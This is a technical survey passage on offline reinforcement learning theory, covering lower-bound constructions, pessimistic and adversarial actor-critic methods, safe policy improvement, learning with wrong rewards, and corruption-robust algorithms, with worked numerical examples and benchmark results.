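*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how a learner can fail even when the log covers a good policy. In state A, action L leads to B, which gives a reward of 1, and action R leads to C. In C, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the log has no records from C. Optimal values are defined by taking the best action in every state, so L and R both have a value of 1. A learner that chooses R must then guess in C, and its average reward is 0.5. A careful learner can avoid R, because the log shows that it leads to a state with no records.

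The construction of Liu and colleagues hides where the actions lead:

1. In the start state, the agent chooses u or v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2, the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. The better-paying action leads to a random state in group B, and the other to a random state in group A. The learner does not know which middle states belong to which group.
2. Each middle state offers a single action, which pays nothing. States in group A lead to a final state s_A, and states in group B to a final state s_B.
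3. In the final state, the agent chooses x, y or z. At s_B, z pays 1 and is the best action. At s_A, z pays 0, while one of x and y pays 1 and the other −2.

The collector chose u and v equally often and always chose z at the end, so the log contains no rewards for x or y. The best policy takes the first action with the higher reward and then z, for an expected return of 3/2 + Δ. An agent that knew the rewards for x and y could take the other first action and still earn 3/2. Without that knowledge, guessing between x and y at s_A earns −0.5 on average, so the learner should choose z there for a reward of 0. The wrong first action therefore lowers this learner's expected return by 1 + Δ, compared with Δ for the fully informed agent.

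There are only four candidate value functions, one for each combination of the better first action (u or v) and the good action at s_A (x or y). All four assign the value 1 to every middle state, and one of them is correct. Completeness also holds, because both final states have a best value of 1 under every candidate. An update therefore gives each middle state the value 1, and the next update gives each first action its expected reward plus 1. The best policy's coverage ratio is 2.

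Pessimistic value iteration would solve this problem if it stored values in a table and had enough records of every middle state. It would give x and y low values for lack of data, value s_A at about 0 and s_B at about 1, and propagate the difference back to the start. None of the four candidates can represent that difference, because realizability guarantees that the class contains the true optimal values, but not that it contains the penalised ones.

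The learner has two ways to find the action that leads to s_B. It can compare the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records. Or it can look for a middle state that appears in two records, once as the result of u or v and once on the way to s_A or s_B. As with shared birthdays, such a match becomes likely once the number of records approaches the square root of the number of states. Liu and colleagues prove that an expected shortfall of at most ε requires a number of records n of at least the order of

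(1/ε) × min( √S, 1/Δ² ).

The factor 1/ε comes from embedding the problem in a larger one where only a fraction 4ε of episodes reach the choice between u and v. With a trillion states, Δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.01, both terms in the minimum are a million, and the formula gives 100 million records. With Δ at 0.1, it gives 10,000. These figures omit a small constant factor, so the proven bounds are lower. In the original problem, with a trillion states and Δ at 0.001, the proof shows only that about 15,000 records per step are too few to bring the expected shortfall down to 1/4.

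Near-ties are harmless in simpler offline problems, because confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ in value. About 1/ε² records are then enough for accuracy ε, however small the gap is. But in this construction, the two actions nearly tie only if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and the log lacks the information the learner would need to do that.

Recording whole trajectories makes the original problem trivial, because a single episode shows whether u leads to s_A or s_B. To restore the difficulty, Liu and colleagues add more layers of middle states. In most of these layers, the collector takes a penalized action half the time, and this action leads to a random state from either group. An episode of H steps shows where u leads only if the collector never took that action, which has probability 2^−(H−4). Of the episodes that reach the choice, one in 64 is informative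 when H = 10, and about one in a million when H = 24. The bound on the number of trajectories becomes the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ², divided by ε and a polynomial in H.

A wide gap does not help a learner when the goal is to match an arbitrary covered policy instead of the best one. Liu and colleagues modify the example so that u's average reward is always 0.1 higher than v's, whichever group u leads to. The comparison policy goes to s_B and chooses z. The learner can soon tell which first action has the higher average reward, but this no longer shows which one leads to s_B. Pessimistic value iteration does have a guarantee against any covered policy.

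### Estimation error and decision complexity

In the four-function example the learner estimates values well. Along the best policy's path, every candidate is within Δ of the truth, and the difficulty lies in choosing an action when several candidates remain. Liu and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into two parts. Their algorithm first keeps all candidates that fit the data. It then considers every environment M whose optimal value function is among them, and chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies, ρ. If the true value function is among the candidates, the expected shortfall is at most

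min_ρ max_M [ J_M(π_M) − J_M(ρ) − λD_M ] + λD_true.

J_M is the expected return in environment M, π_M is the best policy there, and λ is a positive weight that the user chooses. D_M measures how strongly the remaining candidates conflict with M. It is the largest squared average Bellman error of any candidate along the path of π_M. The first part of the bound, the decision complexity, is the worst loss that remains after the best hedge, reduced for environments that conflict with the candidates. The second part, λD_true, is the estimation error. In the four-function example, D_true is at most Δ², or one millionth when Δ is 0.001.

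Many methods based on optimal value functions choose the candidate with the lowest starting value and follow its preferred actions, which can be a poor hedge. Suppose one candidate gives actions x and y the values 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The second has the lower best value, so the method chooses y, which loses a full point if the first candidate is correct. Choosing x loses at most 0.02 under either candidate. Sometimes the best hedge is an action that no candidate ranks first. If x and y are worth 1 and 0 under one candidate and 0 and 1 under another, while z is worth 0.99 under both, choosing z limits the loss to 0.01.

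Any of three conditions keeps the decision complexity under control:

- A value gap. In every state, the best action is better than the second best by at least Δ. The bound grows with H²/Δ², where H is the episode length.
- Regularisation. The objective includes a penalty, such as a KL divergence, for departing from a reference policy. This makes the best policy unique, but the guarantee then concerns the penalised return.
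- A curved decision boundary. The value falls by at least a fixed multiple of some power of the distance from the best action. This condition suits continuous actions such as torques, where neighbouring actions nearly tie and a strict gap is impossible. The theorem covers value functions that are linear in known features.

Three others control the estimation error:

- Bellman completeness, which lets the learner subtract the noise from squared mismatches.
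- Realizable density ratios. A second function class contains w(s, a) = d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) for the best policy π. The learner averages the mismatches with these weights before squaring, so chance variation cancels. In the example with values 50, 0 and 100, the true function's mismatches of +50 and −50 at the first state average to zero.
- Low Bellman rank. The average Bellman error of any function under any policy is a product of two short vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. Each data entry must contain two independent transitions from the same randomly drawn policy, and the drawn policies' vectors must cover the best policy's. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping either requirement makes efficient learning impossible.

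Any condition from the first list works with any from the second, which gives nine combinations. Earlier work had covered two of these, pairing density ratios with either a value gap or regularisation. For the pairing with regularisation, the new analysis reduces the required number of records from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². When ε is 0.01, that is 10,000 records instead of 100 million, ignoring other factors.

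Regularisation combined with completeness gives the first analysis of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) for general function classes, since the log-sum-exp term in its loss is the best value under a KL penalty. The version that Liu and colleagues analyse fits its Bellman targets with a second function class, and it assumes that the state frequencies at each step follow from those at the step before. Let b be the weight on the squared Bellman error and β the weight of the KL penalty. The shortfall in penalised return is at most of the order of

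(H⁴/β²) × ( bH²L/n + HC/b ),

where C is the best policy's coverage ratio and L is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions over the failure probability. Even with the best b, 10-step episodes, β at 0.1, C at 2 and L at 20, the bound falls below 1 only after about 10^17 records. It shows that the error shrinks as 1/√n under single-policy coverage, but it cannot certify a CQL policy trained on a real log.

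Liu and colleagues have not shown that their complexity measure is the best possible, and solving the minimisation exactly is computationally hard.

### Density ratios and covering distributions

Density ratios avoid the earlier impossibility results because they provide the missing information. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, the ratio for action 2 is positive on planted states and zero on unplanted ones. A class that contains the right ratio for every possible environment must therefore contain a different ratio for each possible planted set, so the logarithm of its size grows with the number of states. Having a small class that contains the right ratio amounts to having prior knowledge of which states matter.

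Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, combined density ratios with a value gap. Their method depends on the gap of the candidate it selects, which may be much smaller than the true gap. To get a guarantee in terms of the true gap, the user had to know its size or interact with the environment, neither of which is needed for the algorithm of Liu and colleagues.

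Zhan, Huang and colleagues use regularisation instead. They search for visit frequencies that maximise average reward, requiring each state's frequency to equal the inflow from the start and from other states. Writing each frequency as w(s, a)μ(s, a) turns the sums into averages over the data. A penalty on large ratios breaks the tie between L and R in their example, because it excludes frequencies for C, where the data has no records. The method requires one class that contains the ratio for the penalised problem's best policy and another that contains the matching value function. To turn the ratio into a policy, it also needs the collector's action probabilities, or an imitation of them learned from the data.

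Mao (2023) objects in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* that a guarantee relative to a penalised optimum may be meaningless for the actual return. Zhan, Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee relative to the unpenalised optimum by choosing the penalty weight according to the desired accuracy, but the function classes must then contain the functions for that weight.

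Mao avoids both the gap and the penalty, but requires extra information about where good policies go. An example with four states in a row, numbered 4, 3, 1, 2 from left to right, shows why. The agent starts in state 1. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and state 4 gives 1/γ per step for ever. Going right once or left twice gives the same return, which is 99 when γ is 0.99. Suppose the learner has reliable values only for states 1 and 2. Going left from state 1 looks optimal, and it is if the agent goes left again from state 3. But a policy that goes right from state 3 moves between states 1 and 3 for ever and receives no reward.

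The remedy is for the user to supply a covering distribution that includes the states near-optimal policies visit, even policies that change their rule over time. The dataset must also cover the paths an optimal policy takes from any of these states. A more precise covering distribution reduces how much the dataset must cover. So does a larger value gap, because fewer policies are then near-optimal.

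### What a user can check

A user can't confirm realizability from a log, because the true value function is unknown. The user can detect some failures of completeness by fitting the network and a much larger one to the same updated targets. If the larger network predicts held-out targets better, completeness fails. But this test would miss the failure in the construction of Foster and colleagues, where each middle state appears about once and there is no pattern for the larger network to learn.

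Density ratios are only partly testable. Any valid ratio must average to 1 over the data and satisfy the inflow condition, but passing both checks shows only that the ratio belongs to some policy, which may not be the best one. In the two-action log, the ratios for "always A" (1.01 and 0) and "always B" (0 and 100) both pass. The log can also show that a proposed policy takes unrecorded actions in recorded states, but not what would happen in other states.

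The value gap depends on the true values of all actions, including unrecorded ones. If realizability holds, the smallest gap among the remaining candidates is a lower bound on the true gap. For a large network, that minimum is hard to find, and the gap computed from a single trained network may not be a lower bound.

Users know more about how the log was stored. Keeping episode identifiers takes almost no storage, and in the short-episode version of the four-function example it makes an impossible problem easy. Recording which policy version produced each episode is a first step towards the paired samples that low Bellman rank requires. It also helps to know that an environment is deterministic, as some game emulators are, because the variance term then disappears. Foster and colleagues note that realizability and all-policy coverage are sufficient in that case. Two different outcomes for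 the same state and action would disprove determinism.

Regularisation is the only condition that users can impose themselves. Adding a KL penalty satisfies the decision condition in any environment, but the guarantee then applies to the penalised return rather than the original one. The user still has to make an assumption about completeness or density ratios to satisfy the estimation condition.

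## Guarantees relative to the data collector, and learning from wrong rewards

The guarantees so far compare the learned policy with the best policy the data covers, and most need conditions that a user cannot confirm. A weaker guarantee is often enough. For example, a hospital might adopt a new treatment rule if it knew patients would do no worse than under its doctors' current practice. Researchers call this goal safe policy improvement.

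### Comparing two policies in the same environment

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) calls a policy safe if its true return is at least that of a given baseline, such as the policy in current use. A safe policy in this sense may still crash often if the baseline does.

The method starts from a model of the environment, estimated from data, and a bound on the model's error for each state-action pair. The environments within these bounds form an uncertainty set. The obvious test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst return over the set is at least the baseline's best return, is too strict because it can evaluate the two policies in different environments. Suppose the new policy earns 1 point more than the baseline on the first step, and both then pass through a state that may yield anything from −10 to 10. The new policy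 is better by 1 in every environment, but the test rejects it because its worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is 10.

Petrik and colleagues instead maximise the worst-case difference:

max_π min_M [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_B) ],

where M ranges over the uncertainty set and π_B is the baseline. The baseline itself scores zero in every environment, so the maximum is never negative. If the true environment belongs to the set, the solution is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

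The best solution may have to randomise. In one of their examples, the first option returns 3 in one environment and 1 in another, the second returns 2 in both, and the baseline returns 2 and 1. Each option alone beats the baseline by 1 in one environment but only ties with it in the other. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected gain of 1/2 over the baseline in both.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist for large cases. Petrik and colleagues approximate it by treating the model as exact for the baseline's own actions, which usually have plenty of records. An algorithm can solve this simplified problem in polynomial time, but the safety argument then depends on how accurate the model is for those actions.

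The same comparison changes the decision on the two-action log, where the collector chose B 1% of the time. If a policy chooses B with probability p, its average reward differs from the collector's by (p − 0.01) × (B's mean − A's mean). With the earlier margins of error, the difference in means lies between −0.17 and 0.44, so any policy that doesn't copy the collector's proportions could do worse than the collector. The pessimistic learner's choice, "always A", might lose about 0.004 per decision relative to the collector. If B's average stayed at 0.9, a learner that uses this comparison would need 28 records of B before switching to it, while the pessimistic learner would need 16.

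A simpler method, SPIBB, applies the idea by counting how often each state-action pair appears in the data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for every pair with too few records and can redistribute only the remaining probability.

According to *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025), most such guarantees concern offline problems small enough to represent in a table. The paper extends the theory to online deep learning by keeping each new policy close to the current one, and its algorithm matched or exceeded the performance of standard methods on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) also aims to prevent accidents by adding a shield, which removes actions that may lead to states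 the user has marked as unsafe. The shielded learner had better average and worst-case results than the unshielded one, especially when data was scarce.

### A game between an actor and a critic

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the relative comparison to train neural networks without a model of the environment. Its method, ATAC, pairs a policy π (the actor) with a value function f (the critic). The critic is chosen to fit the data while rating the actor as low as possible relative to the collector.

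Two averages over the data define the game. In both, a is the recorded action, and f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions that π would take in s:

L(π, f) = average of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

E(π, f) = average of [ f(s, a) − (exact Bellman update of f under π)(s, a) ]².

L is the actor's estimated advantage over the collector, and E measures how badly f conflicts with the recorded rewards and transitions. For each policy π, the critic f^π minimises L(π, f) + βE(π, f). The actor chooses π to maximise L(π, f^π), accounting for how f^π changes with π. A small β lets the critic fit the data less closely, which makes the learner more pessimistic.

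The proof that the result is no worse than the collector, whatever the value of β, takes four steps:

1. For the true value function Q^π, L(π, Q^π) equals (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_D)), where π_D is the collector. This is a standard identity, the performance difference lemma.
2. Q^π satisfies its own Bellman equation, so E(π, Q^π) = 0.
3. The critic minimises L + βE, so L(π, f^π) + βE(π, f^π) cannot exceed L(π, Q^π). Since E is never negative, L(π, f^π) is at most (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_D)).
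4. If the actor copies the collector, L is zero for every f. The actor's maximum is therefore at least zero, and by step 3 its return is at least the collector's.

The argument assumes that the critic's class contains the value function of every candidate policy, that the actor's class contains the collector, and that the data come from the collector's own visits to states. It also assumes that the averages are exact and the game is solved.

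With n records, Cheng and colleagues prove a bound of the form

J(π_D) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) × √(d/n) + β × V_max² d/((1 − γ)n) + optimisation error,

where d grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, d is 20 and n is a billion, the first two terms come to about 1.4 + 0.02β points out of 100, ignoring constants. A large β thus weakens the guarantee when data is finite.

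The two-action log shows the same dependence on β. With no other limits on the critic, its worst case on this log amounts to the chi-squared penalty that CQL produces, with weight 1/(2β). A larger β therefore makes the actor choose B more often. If B's true mean is 0.17 below A's, the loss relative to the collector is about 0.0005β per decision.

The optimisation error is harder to control. The theoretical algorithm needs an actor that performs well against the whole sequence of critics in training, and it returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient way to train such an actor only for linear value functions and a simple family of policies. Their neural-network version uses ordinary gradient steps, which don't have this guarantee.

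Unlike many guarantees of near-optimality, this one does not require Bellman completeness. Competing with any policy that the data covers requires both completeness and a β that grows with the size of the dataset at a prescribed rate, and the error then shrinks only as n^(−1/3).

### From imitation to improvement

When β is zero, the recorded rewards and transitions don't affect the critic. A sufficiently flexible critic can then assign high values to the collector's actions and low values to all others, so the actor's best response is to imitate the collector.

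Other pessimistic methods do not have this fallback. If a critic minimises a policy's estimated starting value, then without the Bellman term it can give every policy the same lowest value, and the actor learns nothing. Cheng and colleagues show that CQL has a similar problem, because without its Bellman term it assigns equal values to all actions in a state.

A user can therefore start with β at zero, raise it gradually and test each policy until the return drops. The tests require some interaction with the environment, but in theory none of the tested policies is much worse than the current one.

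Cheng and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. On one dataset for the one-legged hopper, ATAC outperformed the collector for β from 0.01 to 10. A version that minimised the absolute value instead outperformed the collector only in a narrow range of β.

Results were less uniform when Cheng and colleagues compared checkpoints from all values of β, including poor values and unfinished training runs. On one dataset for the two-legged walker, about nine in ten checkpoints beat the collector by roughly 10% or more. On a hopper dataset recorded from many versions of a learning policy, the median checkpoint's return was more than six times the collector's, but three in ten checkpoints had returns about 90% or more below the collector's.

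When trained on human demonstrations for a simulated robot hand, ATAC fell short of the demonstrators even with β tuned. It scored 53 against their 208 on a pen-handling task, and 0.1 against their 86 on moving an object. None of the other methods in the comparison matched the demonstrators either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' actions depended on more than the current state, so the actor's policy class did not contain the demonstrators' policy.

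Even when the guarantee holds, it may be weak. The random hopper dataset comes from a collector that scores 1.2 on a scale where an expert scores 100, so a policy that falls over almost immediately can satisfy the guarantee. When the data comes from a mixture of collectors, the guarantee is relative to their average performance. One D4RL dataset for the half-cheetah, a running robot, combines equal amounts of data from a policy that scores about 41 and an expert that scores about 88, so the guaranteed score is about 64. ATAC reached 95, but that result depended on tuning β and on the data covering the expert's behaviour.

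Mixtures also make the assumption about the actor's class harder to satisfy. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. ATAC's policy network outputs a single bell-shaped distribution over actions, so it cannot reproduce both behaviors without giving substantial probability to driving straight at the obstacle.

### Replacing every reward

With β at zero, ATAC learns without rewards by design. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimistic learners can also succeed when they use rewards that are all wrong. Theories of corrupted data usually limit the fraction of altered records, but Li and colleagues replaced every reward in three ways: with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward.

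They trained five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, have proofs based on pessimism. The others are CQL; IQL, another widely used offline method; and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. The table shows some of ATAC's scores, measured with the true reward. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data is everything recorded while that policy was learning.

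| Dataset | Collector | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
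| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, training with the wrong rewards gave better results than training with the true ones, and far better results than the collector's. Simple imitation scored 53. With negated rewards, the other four algorithms also beat the collector, scoring 63 to 89.

The hopper's reward explains part of this. An episode ends when the hopper falls, and the true reward includes a bonus for every step it stays up. In the medium dataset, the score is almost proportional to episode length. The collector lasted 457 steps on average, while ATAC lasted nearly the full 1,000 with each wrong reward. Half-cheetah episodes all have the same length, and the wrong rewards gave no such advantage there.

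Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward, by running trial policies and measuring their scores under the true reward. The true reward therefore still influenced the results through the choice of settings, and a user without access to it could not repeat this step.

Second, they removed the transitions in which the hopper or walker fell from the data with wrong rewards. This change alone may explain most of CQL's failures on the walker. On the medium data, CQL scored 81 with the original log and 2 with zero rewards, but it also scored 2 with the true rewards after they removed the falls. Removing the falls hardly changed ATAC's score with true rewards.

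Li and colleagues also used 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm performs tasks such as pushing objects and opening drawers. Each dataset had 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same policy with added noise. On the pushing task, imitation succeeded 19% of the time. ATAC succeeded 48% of the time with either true or zero rewards, and 27% with negated rewards. But imitation did better on opening a drawer, succeeding 88% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with true rewards and 35% with zero rewards.

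### Why staying inside the data can be enough

A small grid world shows the mechanism. Touching a key gives a reward of 1 and touching lava gives −1. The recording stops early if the agent touches lava, and otherwise continues up to a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Li and colleagues ran pessimistic value iteration on these recordings, and it learned to reach the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while a policy that imitated the data failed.

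The arithmetic is easy to follow in a simplified version. Suppose recordings stop after 10 steps at most, the learner plans for 20, and it assumes a reward of −1 for every step beyond the recorded data. One route touches lava on step 4, another wanders until the time limit, and a third reaches the key. The learner values the three routes as follows:

- With the true rewards: −17 for the lava, −10 for wandering and 1 for the key.
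- With zero rewards: −16, −10 and 0.
- With negated rewards: −15, −10 and −1.

The order is the same each time because the assumed losses after a recording ends outweigh the recorded rewards. Random rewards between 0 and 1 would not change the order either.

Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It requires planning ahead rather than copying recorded actions one at a time, because an action that is common in the data may still lead to a state where the recordings end.

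They prove, informally, that a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data comes close to the best true return if the data cover an optimal policy and if every policy that stays inside the data and maximises the recorded reward is good.

The proof has two parts. First, the learned policy does well under the recorded rewards and also under any reward function that matches them inside the data but is much lower outside it. One such function subtracts a large penalty for every step outside the data. To do well under this function, the policy must nearly maximise the recorded reward among policies that stay inside the data. Li and colleagues prove this property for several algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, though their analysis ignores the difficulty of finding such a policy.

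The second part is an assumption about the data, called positive data bias. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a class of reward functions if, for every reward function in the class, the policies that maximise that reward while staying inside the data fall at most ε short of the best true return. The full definition also allows for policies that do this only approximately. If ε is zero, the bias is infinite, and maximising any reward in the class while staying inside the data achieves the best true return.

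Data from an optimal policy has infinite positive bias, since following that policy is the only way to stay inside the data. This is consistent with the half-cheetah expert data, on which all of ATAC's scores were above 92. However, good average behaviour is not enough. If an expert occasionally takes a terrible action and the recording continues, a policy that always takes that action may also stay inside the data. An imitator would make the mistake only as often as the expert did, but a learner with a wrong reward might make it every time.

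The theorem also implies that if the data contains only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, a pessimistic learner will probably remain there too. To test this, Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleted every transition that had a safety cost, and trained ATAC on the rest with the true rewards. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, while the best specialised method for each dataset did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

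### When the data favours the wrong behaviour

The bias can also work against the user. Suppose a factory stops recording a robot as soon as it finishes a job, without marking the job as complete, but records unsuccessful runs for all 20 steps. If a run finishes on step 6 with a reward of 1, the learner counts each of the 14 missing steps as −1, so the run's total is 1 − 14 = −13. A run that achieves nothing totals 0, so training favors it even though every recorded reward is correct.

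Marking the finish as a state where the robot can remain would solve this problem, because the successful run would then be worth 1. Li and colleagues changed Meta-World similarly, by adding a marker to the end of each successful run. In the original version, successful and failed runs all last 500 steps, so the data generally has no positive bias. Marking failures this way is harmful. If the log records a fall as a permanent state, the learner can stay inside the data by falling, which is why Li and colleagues removed the falls.

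Social biases in the data cause a similar problem. If a lender's records contain no loans to some group, a pessimistic learner will avoid such loans, and relabelling the recorded rewards can't supply the missing outcomes.

Broader data can make a learner more sensitive to reward errors. If all rewards are set to zero, the learner rates every policy that stays within the data as equally good. Adding new states and actions can only enlarge this set of policies, and some of the added policies may be bad. With correct rewards, the learner can distinguish the good policies from the bad ones and may find a better policy than before.

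The hopper data shows both effects. Switching from medium to the more varied medium-replay data raised ATAC's score with true rewards from 85 to 102, but lowered its score with negated rewards from 92 to 48. The half-cheetah's medium-expert data is a starker case. Both the fast expert and the slower policy stay inside the data, and ATAC scored 41 with negated rewards, about the same as the slower policy.

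Wide coverage therefore helps when the rewards are reliable but can hurt when they are not. An online learner has even less protection, because it can follow a wrong reward anywhere in the environment. A faulty verifier poses this kind of risk for language models that generate their own training answers.

### Checking whether the rewards matter

These results also affect benchmarks. A high score may show that an algorithm makes good use of rewards, or only that the dataset leads any cautious learner to good behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest training with wrong rewards as well as true ones, and estimating the positive bias as

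J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable return and J_worst the lowest true return among the policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100, ATAC's scores give about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.9 for medium-replay. Since the true returns have to be measured, this check suits a simulator better than a hospital.

Some later work accounts for this problem. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the survival instinct when explaining its choice of evaluation data, and uses medium-replay datasets for its main experiments. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports two reference scores for every offline task, one from training with the true rewards and one from training with all rewards set to zero. If the two scores are close, the task is a poor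 test of a learned reward function's quality.

Robustness to wrong rewards also varies between algorithms. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking in Occluded Pedestrian Crossing* (2025) found that, on a simulated driving task, zero reward labels disrupted the training of IQL and CQL much more than that of BPPO. The comparison is based on rewards during training, which may not reflect how well the finished policies drive.

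A system may improve despite wrong rewards for reasons other than pessimism. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studied language models that see their earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt. With the rewards flipped, the models still performed well above random sampling on all three benchmarks.

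## Bounds on the damage from corrupted records

Pessimistic learners can cope with wrong rewards when the data keeps them close to good behaviour. Records can also be wrong in other ways, such as when a sensor logs a false position, a script pairs a state with the wrong successor, or a seller edits a driving log to make dangerous manoeuvres look safe. Theorists model all such errors as the work of an adversary who arbitrarily alters a fraction ε of the data. The learner does not know which records are false.

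### Changes during and after collection

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) assume that an adversary corrupts the data after collection. The adversary inspects a clean dataset of N transitions, replaces up to εN of them with arbitrary ones, which may contain different states and actions, and leaves the rest unchanged.

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) study changes made during data collection. At each step, an adversary sees the collector's state and action, then alters the reward and next state before the collector sees them. Suppose someone pushes a warehouse robot a metre to the left between two steps. Every later record in that episode differs from what it would have been, but each still correctly shows what the robot's action did in the state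 it was in, so counting all of these records as corrupted would exaggerate the damage.

Ye and colleagues therefore measure each step's departure from the true environment by the change in expected reward plus next-state value, and sum these changes to get a total ζ. The push counts once, and small changes count less than large ones. A verifier that mismarks a language model's answers during training also corrupts data in this way.

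It also matters whether corruption is measured in transitions or trajectories. In a log of 1,000 trajectories with 100 transitions each, 1% of the transitions is 1,000, enough to alter one in every trajectory. An adversary limited to 1% of the trajectories can alter only ten of them, but can rewrite those completely.

### A loss that more data cannot remove

Zhang and colleagues study environments that are linear in d known features, with episodes of H steps and expected rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below the order of dHε. This holds however large the dataset is, and even if the learner chose in advance how often to record each state and action. The adversary only needs to alter rewards, and can do so without looking at individual records first.

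In the proof, the adversary concentrates its changes on one action. Suppose a one-step problem has 50 actions, each with 2% of the records, and all rewards are 0 or 1. An adversary who can alter 1% of the log can change half the records for one action, X. Suppose X's average reward in the log is 0.75, and another action's true average is known to be 0.5. Either the records are unaltered, or X's true average is 0.25 and the adversary changed half its rewards from 0 to 1. The data looks the same in both cases, so whichever of the two actions the learner chooses, it loses 0.25 in average reward in one of them.

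With at least 100 actions, the rarest action appears in at most 1% of the records, and the adversary can rewrite all of that action's records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε.

Ordinary robust statistics has no such dependence on d. When the task is to estimate one average between 0 and 1, falsifying 1% of the records can shift the estimate by only about 0.01. A reinforcement learner must estimate many averages from one pool of data, and the adversary can choose which to attack. In the two-action log with 990 records of A and 10 of B, altering ten rewards can move A's average by at most about 0.01, but it can set B's average to any value.

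### Value iteration with robust regression

When the data covers every direction in feature space, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm comes within a factor of about H² of this limit. It works backwards from the last step, like pessimistic value iteration, but fits the values with robust regression instead of ordinary least squares. Robust regression limits how much a small group of records can change the fitted weights. The theory assumes a regression method with a stated error guarantee, and statisticians have developed several such methods.

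Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data distribution, where φ is the feature vector. It measures how much data there is in the least-recorded direction. In the tabular case, it is the share of the rarest state-action pair. If ξ is positive, the algorithm needs no penalty, and with unlimited data its shortfall is at most on the order of H³ε/ξ, provided the noise in the rewards is no larger than H. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so ξ cannot exceed 1/d, and the bound is at best on the order of H³dε. For the two-action log, ξ is 0.01, so the bound is already vacuous when ε is 1%.

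Without full coverage, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty for possible corruption. In a table, this penalty is about H√(ε/μ(s, a)), where μ(s, a) is the share of the data that comes from the state-action pair (s, a). With ε at 1% and H at 1, the penalty is 0.10 for A and 1 for B. An earlier penalty from online learning, Hε/μ(s, a), would be 0.01 for A and still 1 for B. But in linear models the earlier penalty can grow rapidly as coverage of some direction disappears, so Zhang and colleagues use the looser square-root penalty.

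The resulting guarantee holds against any comparison policy that the data cover. Corruption contributes a term of order H²d√(κε), where κ is a linear version of the coverage ratio and equals that ratio in the tabular case. The square root weakens the bound, since √ε is 0.1 when ε is 0.01. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, also found an error proportional to √ε when the environment reacts to the deployed policy, as when recommendations change users' tastes. Their analysis requires data on every state-action pair.

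### An unknown amount of corruption

The penalty contains ε, so the user has to supply it. Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, no algorithm can avoid this. Suppose a log has a million records, and action B appears in 1% of them. All 10,000 records of B show a reward of 1, while A's rewards average 0.5. Two histories explain the log equally well:

- The records are honest, and B always pays 1.
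- B always pays 0, and an adversary changed all 10,000 of its rewards.

An algorithm that finds the best covered action whenever the data is clean must choose B, so it loses 0.5 per decision in the second history. More data does not help, because the number of records the adversary can corrupt grows with the dataset. Coverage of the best action does not help either, because the log covers it in both histories, with a ratio of 100 for B in the first and 1.01 for A in the second. A user who knows that corruption may reach 1% can choose A, but loses 0.5 per decision if the records are clean.

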